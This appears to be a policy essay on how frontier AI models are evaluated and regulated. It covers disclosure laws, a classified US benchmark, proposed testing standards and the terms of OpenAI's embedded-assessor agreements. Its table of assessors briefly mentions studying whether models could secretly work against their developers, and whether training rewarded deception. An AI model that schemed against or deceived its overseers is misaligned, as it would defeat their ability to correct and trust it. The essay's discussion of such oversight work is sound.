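Nuclear regulators can focus on a few kinds of accident that would damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators can specify in advance which health effects a trial must measure. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) points out that AI has a much broader and vaguer set of possible harms. Even for chemical and biological weapons, a developer has to decide which weapons and which attackers to worry about, and how much a model would help each attacker. When Karnofsky wrote, there were no past cases to help answer these questions.

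Developers that worry about different threats will build different tests. A company that fears amateurs might measure whether students can follow a model's laboratory instructions, while one that fears a well-funded state might measure whether the model can design something new. A model that explains things poorly could do badly on the first test and well on the second without either company having made a mistake.

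The US government has its own priorities. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) is developing a classified benchmark that measures advanced cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger was biological might not qualify for the government's review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a wider shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against external threats such as cyberattacks. Better measurement alone would not settle which of these dangers deserves the most attention.

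### Secret tests and secret contracts

Some secrecy is needed to keep dangerous details from attackers and to keep test questions out of training data, but it also stops evaluators from learning which methods work and copying them.

Commercial contracts add to the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes the company's agreements with outside testers, who had to sign non-disclosure agreements and get written approval before publishing. The terms of the agreement and anything testers discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI gives good reasons for some of this, such as protecting trade secrets and correcting factual errors, and it says that payment never depended on the results. Still, an evaluator negotiating for more time or better access would find it hard to learn what others had obtained.

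Developers also leave out details that would be harmless to publish. According to The Next Web, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford found that GPT-6 Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% could be due to chance.

### Evaluators need the companies' cooperation

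SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release. It had to narrow the evaluation and got only four business days, NPR reports. According to a standard that several evaluators follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, said outsiders often got just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

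Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a rushed test may learn nothing about the model, and the company can release it anyway or choose a more accommodating evaluator. Evaluators therefore cannot easily insist on common criteria, even if they agree among themselves.

Evaluators' independence can also be limited in less obvious ways. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. Ties like these are why readers can't take an evaluator's independence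 for granted, though the disclosures don't show that METR softened any finding.

More evaluators would help, but only a few dozen such organisations exist worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom. Like boards, these organisations have trouble finding experts with no ties to the companies.

### What the law requires

Current laws concentrate on what developers disclose and whether they follow their own rules.

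| Rule | What it asks of developers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each covered model | Where to set risk tiers and which safeguards to attach |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework, follow it and report on new models | Which thresholds are strict enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers publish safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Which test results are acceptable |
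| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Criteria that all auditors agree on |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Companies may give the government early access to models | The test and its thresholds, which are not public |

The EU's model reports are the most detailed of these documents. Under METR's template, which draws on the Code, a developer assesses a model's risks before release and reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The template also calls for tests that others can reproduce and that reveal something about behaviour outside the test. But METR notes that the Code does not prescribe the template's definitions of risk tiers or the safeguards attached to them. Two signatories could submit equally thorough reports that use different risk thresholds. The public may see only summaries of these reports.

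California asks large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. Where no consensus exists, a developer has to rely mostly on its own judgement, so two companies can both obey the law with frameworks that aren't comparable.

Audits have a similar limit. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but would need a standard for acceptable safety to conclude that the model was safe enough to release. The White House Accord doesn't supply one either.

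Australia may go further. On 10 November 2026, its government announced plans for a law that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, with a regulator to enforce it. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that there is not yet a draft bill, a start date or a threshold for deciding which models the law would cover.

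### A federal framework that the public can't read

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directed federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark for identifying "covered frontier models" and a voluntary programme in which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order rules out using this programme to create a mandatory licence for new models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it. The White House appears not to have published it since.

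A developer can decline to join the programme but cannot opt out of the classification. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies could neither see nor contest the NSA's benchmark. The agency may tell a developer about its assessment only "as appropriate", according to Breaking Defense. The secrecy may also favour the biggest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework.

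In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government needs to keep some technical details secret. She argues that it could still publish which capabilities trigger a review, how long the review can last and how a developer can appeal. Export controls provide a precedent, since the government has for decades published the strength of encryption that falls under the rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. She also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed and with what outcomes.

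A Semafor columnist thinks the secrecy conceals less than critics fear, because the science is too new for the government to have a reliable test to hide. He also sees the framework as a way for the government to learn early about new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a plausible defence of classifying the results but a poor reason to keep the procedure secret, since a new and uncertain method would benefit most from outside criticism.

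The government has also become a less useful source of public evidence. The Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### What each proposed standard covers

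The main attempts to fill the gap standardise different things, so a company could follow several of them at once.

| Attempt | What it standardises | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | What a developer reports about each test | Published in 2025; voluntary |
| AEF-1 | The conditions in which an outside evaluator works | In voluntary use by several evaluators |
| AI assurance levels (AALs) | How thorough an audit is and how much confidence it can support | Proposed |
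| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI work | In use; Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Testing before release, incident reports and auditors' qualifications | Planned; no confirmed launch |

STREAM was first written for chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to explain, for example, which danger a test relates to, how they got the best performance out of the model and how people scored on the same task. A report that followed STREAM would have made the difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores obvious. However, STREAM does not define an acceptable score.

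AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a checklist about independence, access and transparency. It was useful to readers of SecureBio's report on Astra, who could compare the four days SecureBio got with the 20 the standard recommends. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AEF-1 does not require access to a company's development process, its underlying code or the people who built the model. An evaluator could meet the standard and still miss an unsafe practice inside the company.

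*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines the assurance levels, which run from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, auditors need deep access for months and the authority to interview staff about how things work in practice. At present, "independently tested" can describe anything from a few days with a chatbot to months inside a company. A dashboard could use the assurance levels to show how closely someone had checked a rating.

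ISO/IEC 42001 is the most established of these standards but the furthest from measuring danger. According to Bodkin and colleagues, its auditors check that management processes exist. A company could document a test fully and assign someone to review it, even if the test measured the wrong thing.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body that could combine several of these functions. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with the other two companies on the project, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would operate without government oversight.

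The proposed authority is modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that nobody has explained what it could do to a company that broke them. FINRA, by contrast, can fine or expel its members and works under a federal regulator. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary body if its standards became inconvenient.

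The founders have not decided whether the authority would test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that they are considering it, partly because some in the industry think the government's testing centre lacks the money and expertise. Membership is also undecided. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but might have to meet the standards if their models became capable enough. Those developers would then have to meet standards that the three founders, their competitors, had helped to write.

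### How much can embedded assessors see?

Another approach is to put outside assessors inside the company, where they can examine how its staff reach their conclusions. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and thezvi has compiled the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable limits |
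|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
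| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will see material that outsiders rarely see, including unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring records. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

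Critics argue that this is far from what Altman promised. Assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

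OpenAI responds that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but he was also its technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

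The critics are right about the promise, since an employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues would have unusually poor access. The assessments could still be valuable, because Apollo doesn't need to read everyone's messages to find out whether OpenAI's training rewarded a model for deception. The more serious gap, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Casual conversations and internal messages would matter most for checking that.

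Anthropic has promised employee-like access to METR's team and to the consulting firm Accenture, which has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR found that Anthropic's and Accenture's press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest. Anthropic's arrangement may offer broader access than OpenAI's, but one of its evaluators has a stronger commercial reason to please the company.

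### Should the industry agree on standards now?

The case for early standards is that companies currently choose their tests, the test conditions and sometimes which results to publish. A common standard would make scores easier to compare and make it easier to spot choices that favour the company. It would also strengthen evaluators' negotiating position, because an evaluator could refuse a four-day test by citing the standard instead of defending its own preference for 20 days. Waiting for the science to mature would leave these choices with the companies while their models become more capable.

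The main danger is that a standard could keep a weak test in use after people have discovered its flaws. For example, lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models to regulate because it is easy to measure and known before training. But De Mooy notes that better algorithms and additional training can make a model much more capable without pushing it over the compute limit. An early standard based on ARC-AGI-3's original harness would have had a similar weakness, since that harness tested models without the memory features that customers use.

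Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argues that companies should treat safety commitments like early versions of a product, publishing imperfect ones, finding the problems and revising them quickly. He thinks mature risk management could take decades to develop, so he finds it unattractive either to halt AI development or to delay all regulation until then. He suggests that critics focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions.

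He argues convincingly that developers need to start before the science is ready. However, frequent revision is not necessarily a good sign. xAI revised its framework by removing its two numeric limits, and Anthropic revised its policy by dropping an unconditional promise to pause. To tell whether a developer has learned something or weakened a commitment, readers need the old rule, the new rule and a reason for the change that they can check. A common reporting standard would provide these and still let developers change their rules.

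Meta and Nvidia oppose a common approach. ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no single public or private body in charge. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, calls AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves and warns that regulation could slow innovation. According to 李, their public opposition stalled a White House plan for a public-private regulator.

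Both sides have commercial interests. Meta would avoid rules written partly by its rivals, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain influence over the rules for everyone else. Zuckerberg's objection is much stronger against a private body that decides which companies' models are safe than against common reporting. A company can take full responsibility for its product and still disclose which harness it used and how many times it ran a test.

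It is therefore least risky to start by standardizing what companies report and how much time and access evaluators get. These rules would stay useful even as tests changed. Standard tests could follow for dangers that several companies already track, with a date by which each test must be reviewed or replaced. Before retiring a test, evaluators could run it and its replacement on the same models to keep results comparable over time.

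Pass marks will be the hardest to agree on, even if measurement improves. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a model would raise the annual chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 1 in 10,000. One government might accept that risk in return for better medicine and faster economic growth, while another might refuse. More accurate tests would help both governments estimate the risk, but could not determine how much risk they should accept.
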